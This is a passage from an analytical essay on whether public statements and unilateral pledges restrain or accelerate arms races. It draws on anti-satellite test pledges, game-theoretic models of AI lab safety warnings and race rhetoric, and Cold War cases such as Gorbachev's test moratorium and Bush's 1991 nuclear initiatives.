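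Only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever carried out such tests, and of these only the United States has made the pledge. The other countries that made it gave up something they had never done. The United States did not give up much either. Carnegie Endowment (2022) notes that the country has an unusually strong interest in limiting debris because it depends heavily on satellites, and that the pledge still allows it to develop the missiles and test them without destroying a satellite. Secure World Foundation, which supports the pledge, adds that it would not prevent a country from using such a missile in war.

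The holdouts have answered with proposals of their own. In October 2026 China's disarmament ambassador told a UN committee that voluntary rules had proved unable to keep weapons out of space, criticised "selective arms control", and recommended a Chinese-Russian draft treaty, according to Xinhua's *中国裁军大使呼吁防止外空军备竞赛和武器化* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* (2026) reports that Russia asked for legal commitments not to place weapons in space, and IANS's *India urges adoption of comprehensive, legally-binding treaty to outlaw arms in space* (2026) reports that India asked for a comprehensive binding treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink look for signs of a norm in the excuses of those who break it, but none of these three proposals is an excuse for blowing up satellites. They may reflect some pressure to appear to favour restraint, but they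 also move the discussion to a wider ban that would take much longer to negotiate.

Supporters have tried to make the American pledge more binding. Italy proposed in 2025 that states consider putting it into legal form. In an annex to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), Sarah Erickson recommends repeated resolutions and regular reports. The General Assembly has endorsed the pledge only once, whereas Russia has brought its own initiative, a promise not to be the first to place weapons in space, to the UN every year since 2014. Two more states joined the Russian initiative in 2025.

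A few years without a test would not show that the pledge is working. Sixteen tests in 54 years is about one every three and a half years. If tests came at random at that rate, a three-year gap would occur about 40 percent of the time even if no state had promised anything. The chance would fall to 5 percent only for a gap of roughly ten years. States can also honour the pledge while competing in other ways. Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (December 2026) reported that senior American defence officials had acknowledged a new phase of military rivalry in orbit.

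### Land mines and nuclear weapons

The campaign against anti-personnel land mines is a much better example of a cascade. By May 1997, about 60 states supported a ban, close to a third of the total. Britain and France, which both made mines, backed it in the middle of that year, and in December more than 120 states signed a treaty in Ottawa. The United States refused to sign, but felt obliged to explain that it needed mines to defend South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take this as evidence that the norm had some influence even on a country that rejected it, since nobody would otherwise have asked the United States to explain itself.

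Russia and China stayed out as well, and that eventually weakened the ban. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because of the Russian threat. A state that doesn't expect to be invaded loses little by giving up mines, so embarrassment may be enough to persuade it. These five had come to value mines more highly, and embarrassment was no longer enough to keep them in the treaty.

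The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has spread only among states that have no nuclear weapons to give up. At the United Nations in 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and more than 70 have since joined, over a third of the world's states. More states have joined the treaty than have made the anti-satellite pledge, but they include none of the states that would have to disarm, all of which are critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. The anti-satellite pledge at least began with one of the four countries that had carried out tests.

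Supporters of the nuclear ban can reply that norms take time. In Finnemore and Sikkink's account of women's suffrage, it took more than eighty years after the first American women's rights convention in 1848 for twenty countries to give women the vote. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years. The comparison is fair, but a theory that allows for eighty years of slow progress is very hard to refute before those years have passed.

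### Who deserves the credit

The same difficulty affects every claim that a statement prepared the way for an agreement. Much else changes over ten years, and someone has usually proposed a limit long before governments adopt it. Suppose governments have a 5 percent chance of agreeing to a particular limit in any year, for reasons unrelated to anyone's speeches. The chance that they agree to it within ten years is then about 40 percent. Campaigners who propose ten such limits can expect to see about four adopted in that time, and to feel vindicated, even if their proposals had no effect.

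The ABM Treaty had many other possible causes. Evangelista lists several influences on Soviet-American cooperation, including rough equality between the two arsenals and the cost of the arms race, which weighed most heavily on the Soviet Union. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful treaties have served several purposes at once, and that the ABM Treaty's backers managed to present it as a step towards disarmament, a source of stability and a way of gaining an advantage. A Soviet leader who did not care about the scientists' theory could still have wanted the treaty because a race in missile defence was expensive and the Americans might win it.

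Historians reply by process tracing, or following a decision step by step through the records. They ask when an argument first reached a government, who carried it, and whether officials changed their position afterwards. For *Unarmed forces*, Evangelista searched Russian archives and interviewed activists and policymakers on both sides. He concluded that contacts across the Iron Curtain "at times" played a crucial role in Soviet policy, by supplying information and ideas to a closed society and encouraging moderate responses over hard-line ones.

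Evangelista found a draft report to the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, dated September 1972, four months after the ABM Treaty was signed. It credits the Pugwash meetings with proposals that governments later used in treaty negotiations, and names the ABM Treaty among six examples. The report was written for officials who knew the system, not to impress foreigners. But it comes from the papers of Millionshchikov, who had taken part in the exchanges and had reason to think well of them. A record of a sceptical minister repeating the scientists' argument before the government changed course would be stronger evidence.

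Process tracing can rule out some explanations. If Soviet officials had decided before 1964 to limit missile defences, the American scientists could not have persuaded them. Process tracing is less good at separating causes that worked together. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who reviewed Soviet plans for missile defence in the early 1980s, had worked on high-powered lasers and could judge the technology for himself, but he had also discussed arms control with American physicists. Nobody, perhaps not even Velikhov, could say exactly how much his expertise and those discussions each contributed to his advice.

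Historians also tend to study proposals that became treaties. Those that led nowhere leave fewer papers and attract fewer researchers, so a set of careful case studies can make statements look more productive than they are. Even a complete archive might prove that the American argument reached Moscow before the Soviet government changed its position, but not that the government would have kept building defences if it had never heard the argument.

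## The view that speaking out can make a rival race harder

Some statements may leave a speaker worse off than silence, even if they don't damage the speaker's credibility. A warning can show a rival that it is falling behind, and an early concession can leave the speaker with little to trade later. This risk depends on who is speaking and whether the rival tends to respond to pressure by racing or by giving way.

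### A warning that reveals a lead

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the software. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) takes the remark as a sign of how a competitor might read such a warning. A company that reports a dangerous capability also reveals that it has built a model with that capability.

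In Ding's model, a lab's safety tests may turn up evidence of a dangerous capability. The lab then chooses whether to publish a warning, which defenders use to protect themselves. The evidence is verifiable, so the lab cannot invent a danger, and the rival believes any warning. But the rival does not know whether the lab is advanced, meaning it has reached a technical milestone and gained a lead that the rival could still close. The rival sees a warning or hears nothing, then decides whether to accelerate its own research.

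| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Share of dangerous findings that come from advanced labs | 0.5 |
| *u* | Chance that the speaker is advanced at which the rival accelerates | 0.4 |
| *K* | What the speaker loses if the rival accelerates | 2 if advanced, 1 if not |
| *k* | Cost of preparing the report | Anything from 0 to 5, all equally likely |
| *b* | Benefit to the speaker of reporting | 1.5 or 2 |
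| *x* | Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | To be found |

A warning makes acceleration look riskier to the rival by confirming the danger, but it also makes catching up look more valuable by hinting that the speaker is ahead. Suppose the rival gains 10 from accelerating if the speaker is advanced and nothing if it is not, and the confirmed danger subtracts 4 in either case. The rival then accelerates if it thinks there is at least a 40 percent chance that the speaker is advanced.

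With a reporting benefit of 1.5, every lab with a reporting cost below 1.5 would publish if the rival never accelerated. Half the warnings would then come from advanced labs, so the rival would want to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated, an advanced lab would lose 2 by publishing and gain only 1.5, so it would stay silent. Only labs that were not advanced would then publish warnings, so the rival would have no reason to accelerate.

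The only stable outcome in which labs publish warnings is a mixed equilibrium, which lies between these two. The rival accelerates just often enough to keep its belief at 40 percent, where it is indifferent between accelerating and waiting. With these numbers, Ding's formula gives *x* = *b*/4, or 37.5 percent. An advanced lab then expects to lose 0.75 from the rival's reaction, so it publishes only if its reporting cost is below 0.75, which happens 15 percent of the time. Other labs expect to lose 0.375 and publish 22.5 percent of the time. Advanced labs therefore publish 15 of every 37.5 warnings, or 40 percent.

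| | Benefit of 1.5 | Benefit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that publish a dangerous finding | 15% | 20% |
| Other labs that publish a dangerous finding | 22.5% | 30% |
| Rival's belief, after a warning, that the speaker is advanced | 40% | 40% |
| Warnings after which the rival accelerates | 37.5% | 50% |
| Accelerations per 1,000 dangerous findings | 70 | 125 |

Raising the benefit from 1.5 to 2, for example with a government reward for reporting, produces a third more warnings but almost four-fifths more accelerations. A regulator who checked only the warnings would find them as accurate as before and from the same mix of labs, so they could easily miss that the race had sped up.

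A real company would not choose its research schedule at random. But Ding shows that much the same thing happens if acceleration costs some rivals more than others, so that only some accelerate after a warning. In that version, a larger reward slightly raises the rivals' belief.

If a law required labs to publish every dangerous finding, half the warnings would come from advanced labs, and the rival would accelerate after every warning. Voluntary warnings alarm the rival less because it knows that advanced labs are more likely than other labs to keep quiet.

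### When a warning still makes accidents less likely

In Ding's model, voluntary warnings sometimes provoke acceleration, but they reduce the risk of accidents on average if a lab's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt both it and its rival. Such a lab would not publish a warning that it expected to make an accident more likely.

Suppose the lab would lose 50 if an accident happened. A warning lowers the chance of an accident by 1.2 percentage points, which is worth 0.6 to the lab before counting the rival's response. The rival accelerates after 15 percent of warnings, and acceleration raises the chance of an accident by 2 points. This adds an average of 0.3 points per warning, so a warning still lowers the risk by an average of 0.9 points.

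An outside reward can reverse the result, because a lab may publish just to get the reward. The other numbers in the table are the same as in the example.

| Outside reward | Total benefit of reporting | Warnings after which the rival accelerates | Accidents prevented per 100,000 dangerous findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 15% | 68 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 30% | 90 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 37.5% | 84 |
| 1.4 | 2.0 | 50% | 50 |
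| 1.8 | 2.4 | 60% | 0 |
| 2.2 | 2.8 | 70% | −70 |

A small reward helps here because labs otherwise ignore the harm an accident would do to others, and so publish too few warnings. A reward above 1.8 causes more accidents than it prevents.

Publicity also counts as an outside reward. If Altman was right that Anthropic's announcement was partly marketing, the reassuring result does not apply to it, although the announcement may still have reduced risk. The result also does not hold if a warning mainly protects the speaker's own customers while the rival's acceleration endangers other people.

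Labs could avoid much of the problem by reporting to defenders in confidence. If confidential reports were the only kind and never leaked, the rival would learn nothing and would keep to its original schedule. But labs can often choose between confidential and public reports. Suppose both kinds earn the outside reward of 1.4, but a confidential report reaches fewer defenders and lowers the chance of an accident by only 0.8 points. A public report is then worth 2 to the lab, compared with 1.8 for a confidential one.

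The rival now accelerates after only 10 percent of public warnings, down from 50 percent. If it accelerated more often, every advanced lab would report confidentially, and the rival could infer that any lab issuing a public warning was not advanced. More labs, both advanced and not, now report their findings, which raises the number of accidents prevented from 50 to about 360. Yet after a public warning, the rival still puts the chance that the speaker is advanced at 40 percent.

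There is much less evidence from the real AI industry. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its models for cyber defence. But the programme had existed since February, and wider access for defenders is not the same as faster research. Ding says it is impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic had also published summaries of the model's test scores, so competitors did not have to infer its progress from the warning.

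OpenAI did respond to news of a competitor's progress on another occasion. It reported starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That shows how quickly a lab can react, but OpenAI was responding to rumours about mathematics, not to a safety warning. Ding also cites a study by Heinle and colleagues, who found that companies' short-term earnings forecasts lead rivals to invest because the forecasts give clues about long-term prospects.

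A warning is most likely to make a rival race harder when the danger it describes is strong evidence of a technical advance and the rival thinks it can still catch up. If the lead looks too large to close, the same news may discourage the rival. A university scientist's warning about a model that is already on sale doesn't reveal a hidden lead.

### Provocateurs and peace rallies

A public message from someone who controls neither government can also change how the two treat each other. In Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model, the governments themselves exchange messages. In their *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), the message comes from a third party in one of the countries, who knows what its own government would do and whose aims are publicly known. A provocateur wants the home government to race, while a pacifist wants it to show restraint even if the rival does not. Both want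 the rival to show restraint.

The effect of speaking out depends on how each government responds to the other's aggression. Their actions are strategic complements if aggression by one makes the other more aggressive, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other back down. Actions are complements when the loss from being caught unarmed is greater than the gain from racing alone, as in the earlier example, where the loss was 1.1 and the gain 0.05. Swapping those two numbers makes the actions substitutes, because a side then loses little by being caught unarmed and gains a lot by racing alone. The table shows the results of Baliga and Sjöström's equations for both cases, with costs of arming spread evenly from 0 to 1.2.

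| | Home government races | Rival races | Both restrain | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements, no message | 33% | 33% | 44% | 11% |
| Complements, with a provocateur | 84% | 78% | 4% | 66% |
| Substitutes, no message | 49% | 49% | 26% | 24% |
| Substitutes, with a pacifist | 11% | 82% | 16% | 9% |

When actions are complements, the provocateur speaks only if the home government is hesitant, meaning that it would rather hold back but would race if it expected the rival to race. The provocation makes each side expect the other to race, so the home government races and the rival almost always does too.

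In the example this happens only 14 percent of the time, but the provocateur's silence also does harm. From it, the rival infers that the home government is not one of the hesitant types. Most of the remaining types will race, so the rival is more afraid than it would be without a provocateur. Every type of government on either side is worse off.

The two governments would do better to ignore the provocateur, and they do so in the babbling equilibrium, which exists here as well. But Aumann's objection applies to an appeal to ignore a provocation, because a government that intended to race would make the same appeal. Baliga and Sjöström add that leaders who do not react may look weak at home. They think Jimmy Carter lost the 1980 presidential election partly because he failed to deal effectively with the hostage crisis in Iran.

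A pacifist's messages have no effect when actions are complements. Any message that made the rival more aggressive would make the home government more aggressive too, which the pacifist doesn't want. The pacifist therefore sends the most calming message whatever the home government is like, so the rival learns nothing from it.

When actions are substitutes, the pacifist has influence and the provocateur has none. Baliga and Sjöström call the pacifist's message a peace rally. The pacifist holds one when the home government would otherwise have raced but will back down if it expects the rival to race. The rival learns from the rally that the home government will give way, so it usually races and the home government backs down, which leaves the home government worse off and the rival better off. In the example, the pacifist makes both a joint race and joint restraint less likely, and Baliga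 and Sjöström conclude that one cannot say in general whether a pacifist is good for peace.

Baliga and Sjöström's historical examples of provocation mostly involve more than words. In one, militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border, where it had sent them after the September 11 attacks, to the Indian border. Their example of a pacifist is the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which proposed unilateral disarmament during the Cold War, but they offer no evidence that its protests emboldened the Soviet Union.

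They also cite statistical studies of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, which suggest that the two sides may respond differently. Berrebi and Klor found that terrorism increased support for Likud, a right-wing Israeli party. Jaeger and Paserman found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, but that Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it. These studies measured responses to attacks, so they provide little evidence of how a rival would respond to a speech.

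Campaigning for restraint is therefore riskiest when the rival exploits weakness. The rival must also believe that the campaigners know or can influence what their government will do, because otherwise it learns very little from a rally.

### Giving up bargaining power

Restraint can also do harm by weakening the speaker's position in later negotiations. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, considered a country that cuts its emissions further than its own interests require. Without an international agreement, other countries may cut less because the first country has already reduced the damage, so total emissions fall by less than the first country's cut. If the countries later bargain over an agreement, total emissions can end up higher than if the first country had acted selfishly.

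The same thing can happen in an arms race. Suppose two governments would each agree to scrap 200 missiles if the other did, for a total of 400. One of them announces that it will scrap 150 without waiting for the other, and it cannot easily rebuild them. When talks begin, it has only 50 left to offer, and the rival scraps only 50 in return. Together they scrap 250 missiles instead of 400, and the government that moved first gives up four times as many as its rival.

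Other economists have found circumstances in which the first move helps. Brandt (2013) argues that a credible unilateral cut can signal that pollution does more damage than other countries had thought, in which case they also cut more and total emissions fall. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, give three reasons a country might respond to cuts elsewhere. It may take advantage of the cleaner air, it may attract polluting industries from abroad, and its income may change. The income effect can outweigh the other two, so the country may cut its own emissions too. Zagonari (1998), in *International pollution problems*, points out that Hoel's framework was static, so it leaves out any trust that a series of steps might build.

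These results are all theoretical. Dodge claims that the Soviet Union took advantage of American restraint on missile defence. If true, this would be an example of a rival doing more because the other side did less, but it would not show that the United States got worse terms in later negotiations.

The risk is greatest when a bargain already looks likely, the rival wants what the speaker is giving up, and the speaker cannot take it back. A conditional pledge avoids this risk, while a government that follows Osgood's method accepts some of it.

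### Talking a race into existence

Governments and companies also make public statements in favour of racing, and these can help cause the race they describe. In the stag hunt table, a side that thinks the other has a 70 percent chance of showing restraint will show restraint too. If American leaders say often enough that they are in a race with China and intend to win it, a Chinese government that would have shown restraint may lower its estimate of the chance of American restraint to 60 percent and race. Its decision would then seem to prove the Americans right. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, such statements would make no difference.

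Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the dangers of both race talk and a real race, including neglect of safety and a higher risk of conflict. They also thought the talk reflected real changes, such as competition for a small number of researchers and China's ambitious national goals.

By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was more critical. In his paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, he argued that the story of a Chinese-American race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remained one. A passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the story as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote that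 American companies use the prospect of Chinese dominance to argue against regulation, while Chinese policy focuses on using AI across the economy.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a huge project to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The article also cites a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which warned in 2024 that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

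These examples show how speakers use race talk in the United States, but there is less evidence of its effect in China. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained about the American government's new AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. If so, the statement weakened people in the rival country who favoured restraint, which is the opposite of the effect Putnam described. But this is one person's account, and the article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it does not independently support his view.

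The influence also seems to have run in both directions. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race emerged in 2017, the year the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology companies and defence circles noticed immediately, so a Chinese statement of ambition may have helped start the American talk that Ó hÉigeartaigh criticises.

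Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not obviously seem, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. If they are right, about nine years of American talk about a race had not yet led China to race, which is a difficulty for the view that such talk is self-fulfilling. They still fear that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold.

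If China starts to race, it will be hard to tell how much talk of a race contributed. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, which would give the Chinese government a reason to build up its own industry whatever Americans said. Such talk is more likely to matter when the rival's leaders are undecided and the speaker can carry out its threats.

The same speaker may call for both racing and restraint. Before Anthropic described the conditions for a joint pause in 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter controls on chip exports. He warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it were allowed to build powerful AI first. A Chinese official who remembered that warning might suspect the pause was another way to preserve an American lead.

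## Do rivals answer in kind? Three Cold War declarations

When Mikhail Gorbachev announced in July 1985 that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons, American officials similarly suspected that he was trying to preserve a Soviet lead. Bidgood and Revill's study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research compares his announcement with two others in which a superpower gave something up without first securing a matching step. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and President George H. W. Bush withdrew most American short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. The Soviet Union matched Bush's step within days. It responded to Nixon's renunciation by signing a treaty that it then broke. The United States kept testing throughout Gorbachev's pause.

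### Nineteen months without a Soviet test

Gorbachev first raised the idea with Reagan in a private letter on 10 June 1985, three months after taking office. He proposed that both countries stop nuclear testing as soon as possible. Shultz passed the letter on and remarked, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*, that at first glance it contained nothing particularly new. Moscow had already told a private American group in April that it was ready to stop on 6 August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*.

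Gorbachev wrote again on 28 July, and the Soviet news agency TASS and state television announced the decision the next day. In the text that the United Nations (1985) circulated, he promised to stop all Soviet nuclear explosions from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until 1 January 1986. The pause would last longer if the United States also stopped testing. The promise was therefore a unilateral initiative for the first five months and a conditional pledge after that.

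The United States kept testing, but Gorbachev extended the pause several times. He ended it only after an American test in February 1987. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the nineteen months in which the Soviet Union conducted none.

Reagan's officials saw the announcement as propaganda, partly because the Soviets seemed to be giving up so little. Some believed the Soviet Union had carried out unusually many tests just before the pause. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests", so a joint halt would only prevent the United States from catching up. NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* reported that he would accept a permanent ban, but only once Washington could match Moscow militarily.

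The way Gorbachev announced the pause also counted against him. Jack Matlock, who advised Reagan on Soviet affairs, later wrote that telling the public and the other government at the same time was "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected". Many officials remembered an earlier moratorium, which Khrushchev had begun in 1958 and abruptly abandoned in 1961. In a December 1985 statement, published by the Reagan Library (1985), the White House complained that the Soviet Union had broken that moratorium with some 40 explosions over several weeks.

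A longer pause was better evidence of sincerity. If the Soviet Union would otherwise have tested about once a month, as the United States did, it gave up about five tests in the first five months and about twenty over the full nineteen. It might not have needed the first few, having just finished a series, but that became a less convincing explanation for the pause with each extension.

Gorbachev also tried to answer the objection that his country might cheat. On 5 December 1985 he offered to let American inspectors visit Soviet test sites if the United States joined the halt. Time magazine reported that the administration suddenly began to listen, because the Soviet Union had refused for 25 years to let foreigners inspect its most sensitive military sites. But the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites* reported that Washington was interested only in the inspections and refused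 to link them to a moratorium.

Later that month Reagan concluded that the United States would have to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack. A build-up begun in 1981 included a new bomber, a new land-based missile and nuclear cruise missiles for submarines, and the country was also researching missile defences. These reasons for testing would have applied even if every official had trusted Gorbachev. As in the prisoner's dilemma, Washington preferred testing to a joint halt, so a more convincing promise would probably not have changed its decision. On testing itself, the moratorium supports the view that words change nothing.

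Officials were probably right that Gorbachev was also seeking an advantage. Bidgood and Revill cite a Soviet paper, prepared for his 1986 summit with Reagan in Reykjavik, that explains how limits on testing could hold back American space weapons. But he could also have been sincere, because a government may want both sides to stop if stopping would hurt its rival more.

### What grew out of the test pause

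The two governments made more progress on verification. Their experts held six meetings on testing between July 1986 and July 1987, and in September 1987 the governments agreed to begin full negotiations. In 1988 they visited each other's test sites and carried out a joint experiment in measuring explosions. In 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground nuclear explosions.

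But Reagan had wanted talks on verification before the moratorium. In September 1984 he proposed that each side's experts visit the other's test sites. On 18 July 1985, ten days before Gorbachev's letter, Matlock (1985) wrote in *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev* that the State Department had been asked to prepare an invitation to the American site. When Gorbachev's letter arrived, American officials hurried to publish the invitation as "a counter to the Soviet ploy", and TASS dismissed it as a distraction. The United States would therefore probably have pursued these talks even without the moratorium. The important change was that Moscow became willing to admit inspectors, which Gorbachev could have offered without halting his own tests.

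The moratorium may have done more for the Soviet Union's reputation. FBIS (1986), the American government's foreign broadcast monitoring service, thought Gorbachev had designed the August 1986 extension mainly to appeal to West European and American critics of Reagan's policy. In Putnam's terms, he was playing on the rival's domestic board. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, whom Bidgood and Revill quote, think he succeeded in presenting his country as peaceful to the American public, American allies and a few of Reagan's officials. Alan Collins argues that Gorbachev began to reduce Western distrust by continuing the pause when the United States refused to join.

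This effect is hard to separate from that of Gorbachev's other initiatives. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials treated this as propaganda too, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes declassified documents. The archive credits Reagan's support and the debate inside his government with helping to bring about the Reykjavik summit. The test moratorium therefore gives some support to the view that statements prepare later agreements, but Gorbachev's other steps may have had the same effect.

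### Bush's offer and an answer in eight days

By September 1991 the Berlin Wall had fallen and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, had dissolved. Moscow and Washington had cooperated against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and in July they had signed START, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. In August hardliners detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within days, but it left American officials worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) explains that officials worried especially about tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for short-range use. These were small, easy to move and scattered across a country that was breaking up.

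On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, including, by Koch's figures, about 2,100 artillery shells and missile warheads. He would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft, take strategic bombers off alert and cancel several missile programmes. He asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not make the American cuts depend on its answer.

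The American armed forces had little use for many of these weapons. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* reports that a staff study for Colin Powell, the country's most senior military officer, had recommended scrapping nuclear artillery because it was expensive, unreliable and largely obsolete. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had also wanted to eliminate all the tactical naval weapons, but Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, report that civilian officials at the Pentagon insisted on keeping some in storage. Earlier that month the Senate had voted against funding three of the missile programmes that Bush cancelled. Even a hostile American government might have given up some of these weapons and programmes, so the offer was weaker evidence of goodwill.

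Gorbachev learned of the plan only hours before the speech, from a letter and a briefing by an American diplomat. Bush then telephoned him. In the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1991), Gorbachev checks that Bush is acting unilaterally and inviting the Soviet Union to consider its own steps, and Bush says he is. Gorbachev replies that much needs clarifying, so he can answer only in principle, but that his answer is positive. He also asks whether the initiative covers nuclear testing, and Bush says the United States is reluctant to include it.

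On 5 October, eight days after the speech, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would destroy its nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off ships and submarines, and halt nuclear testing for a year. American officials had arrived in Moscow that day to argue for a positive response, but the Soviet foreign ministry handed them a copy of Gorbachev's speech. His foreign policy adviser, Chernyaev, wrote in his diary that aides had rushed Gorbachev onto television so that he would not appear to be acting at the Americans' bidding.

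The reductions were very large. Corin gives these estimates of tactical weapons by the researcher Joshua Handler:

| | 1991 | 2001 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,165 | 1,670 | 77% |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 15,000 to 21,700 | 3,590 | 76% to 83% |

### Would Moscow have cut its weapons anyway?

Some of what Gorbachev offered on long-range weapons was not new. He announced the retirement of three submarines already due to go under START, and took bombers off alert although Soviet bombers were not routinely on alert, as Koch points out. He also said he would take 503 long-range missiles off alert, but some of these were already out of service, according to an American assessment in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* (1991).

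Moscow might also have given up its tactical weapons without the initiatives. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that they were becoming obsolete and that Russia would have dismantled them anyway. The Soviet government also had reasons to secure them. They had been spread across 14 of the 15 Soviet republics, according to the National Security Archive (2021), and an armed opposition group in Azerbaijan had tried to seize some. The Soviet military had begun to remove them before Bush spoke. An internal Soviet estimate put the savings from Gorbachev's measures at about 11 billion roubles.

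The timing of the reply is strong evidence that Bush's speech had an effect. Suppose the Soviet Union was certain to announce such cuts at some point in the next five years, with every day equally likely. The chance of the announcement falling in the eight days after the speech would be less than half of one percent. Gorbachev's measures also closely matched Bush's. The speech therefore almost certainly hastened the announcement, even if Arbatov is right that the weapons would have gone eventually.

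Speed mattered because the Soviet Union had less than three months left when Gorbachev replied. Koch suggests that the joint initiative may also have made the weapons easier to collect. Other republics might not have wanted to hand over warheads that would add to Russia's arsenal, but they had less reason to object if Russia would destroy them under an arrangement with the United States. According to Corin, the Russian military had withdrawn all the tactical weapons from other countries by spring 1992.

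Gorbachev also replied before the United States could have destroyed many of its warheads, a task that took until 2003. He was responding mainly to a leader he trusted, who had publicly promised to do something they both wanted. The case is good evidence for the view that talk can coordinate rivals who both prefer restraint. It also gives some support to the preparation view, because the National Security Archive describes Bush as taking up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier.

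The two sides were less willing to follow each other when their interests differed. According to the National Security Archive's *Record of the Main Content of Consultations* (1991), the Soviet delegation asked at a meeting on 6 October about eliminating all tactical naval weapons and putting the air forces' tactical weapons in central storage. The American side wanted to keep some naval weapons and thought the Pentagon would dislike central storage. The Americans wanted to eliminate land-based missiles with several warheads. A Soviet general objected that this would leave the United States with twice as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union, although the two then had about the same number.

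### Cuts that nobody could check

Neither government had agreed to let the other verify its tactical cuts. The Los Angeles Times' *Leaders Approve Ways to Verify Arms Cutbacks* reported at the time that both were unsure how to confirm the timing and extent of the reductions. They exchanged reports at first, but Russia's became less and less informative, and the exchange eventually stopped.

The two sides also disagreed about what they had promised. Both had said they would put some warheads in "central storage". Americans took this to mean sites far from the ships and aircraft that would use them. Russia took it to mean any site run by the defence ministry department in charge of nuclear weapons, and some of those sites were at naval bases.

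In 2004 Russia said it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 percent, but not how many it had started with. That would leave 3,750 weapons if the Soviet Union had 15,000 in 1991, or 5,425 if it had 21,700. Six months later Russia said the initiatives no longer bound it. Sokov and Potter think it probably finished the promised cuts anyway, two or three years later, and they judge the initiatives a success. Koch considers the extent of Russian compliance uncertain. The United States might have reduced this uncertainty by accepting Gorbachev's proposal to negotiate a binding treaty with inspections, but negotiations would have taken time, and the Soviet Union was about to collapse.

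### A renunciation, a treaty and a secret programme

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons and limit its research to defences such as immunisation. He ordered officials to plan the disposal of existing stocks and supported a British proposal for a treaty banning biological weapons. He kept chemical weapons but promised not to be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones.

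Nixon's advisers did not think he was giving up much. His science advisers reported that biological weapons were slow, unreliable and hard to store. The National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great", especially given the large US nuclear arsenal. But military trials had suggested that a large biological attack could work, and in 1964 the Central Intelligence Agency had warned that even many less developed countries could acquire at least some biological or chemical weapons. The United States therefore stood to gain from a ban on weapons it did not need but others might use against it.

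Nixon was also under pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. One petition against the herbicides had 5,000 signatures. Giving up biological weapons let him offer his critics real disarmament while keeping chemical weapons that the military valued more.

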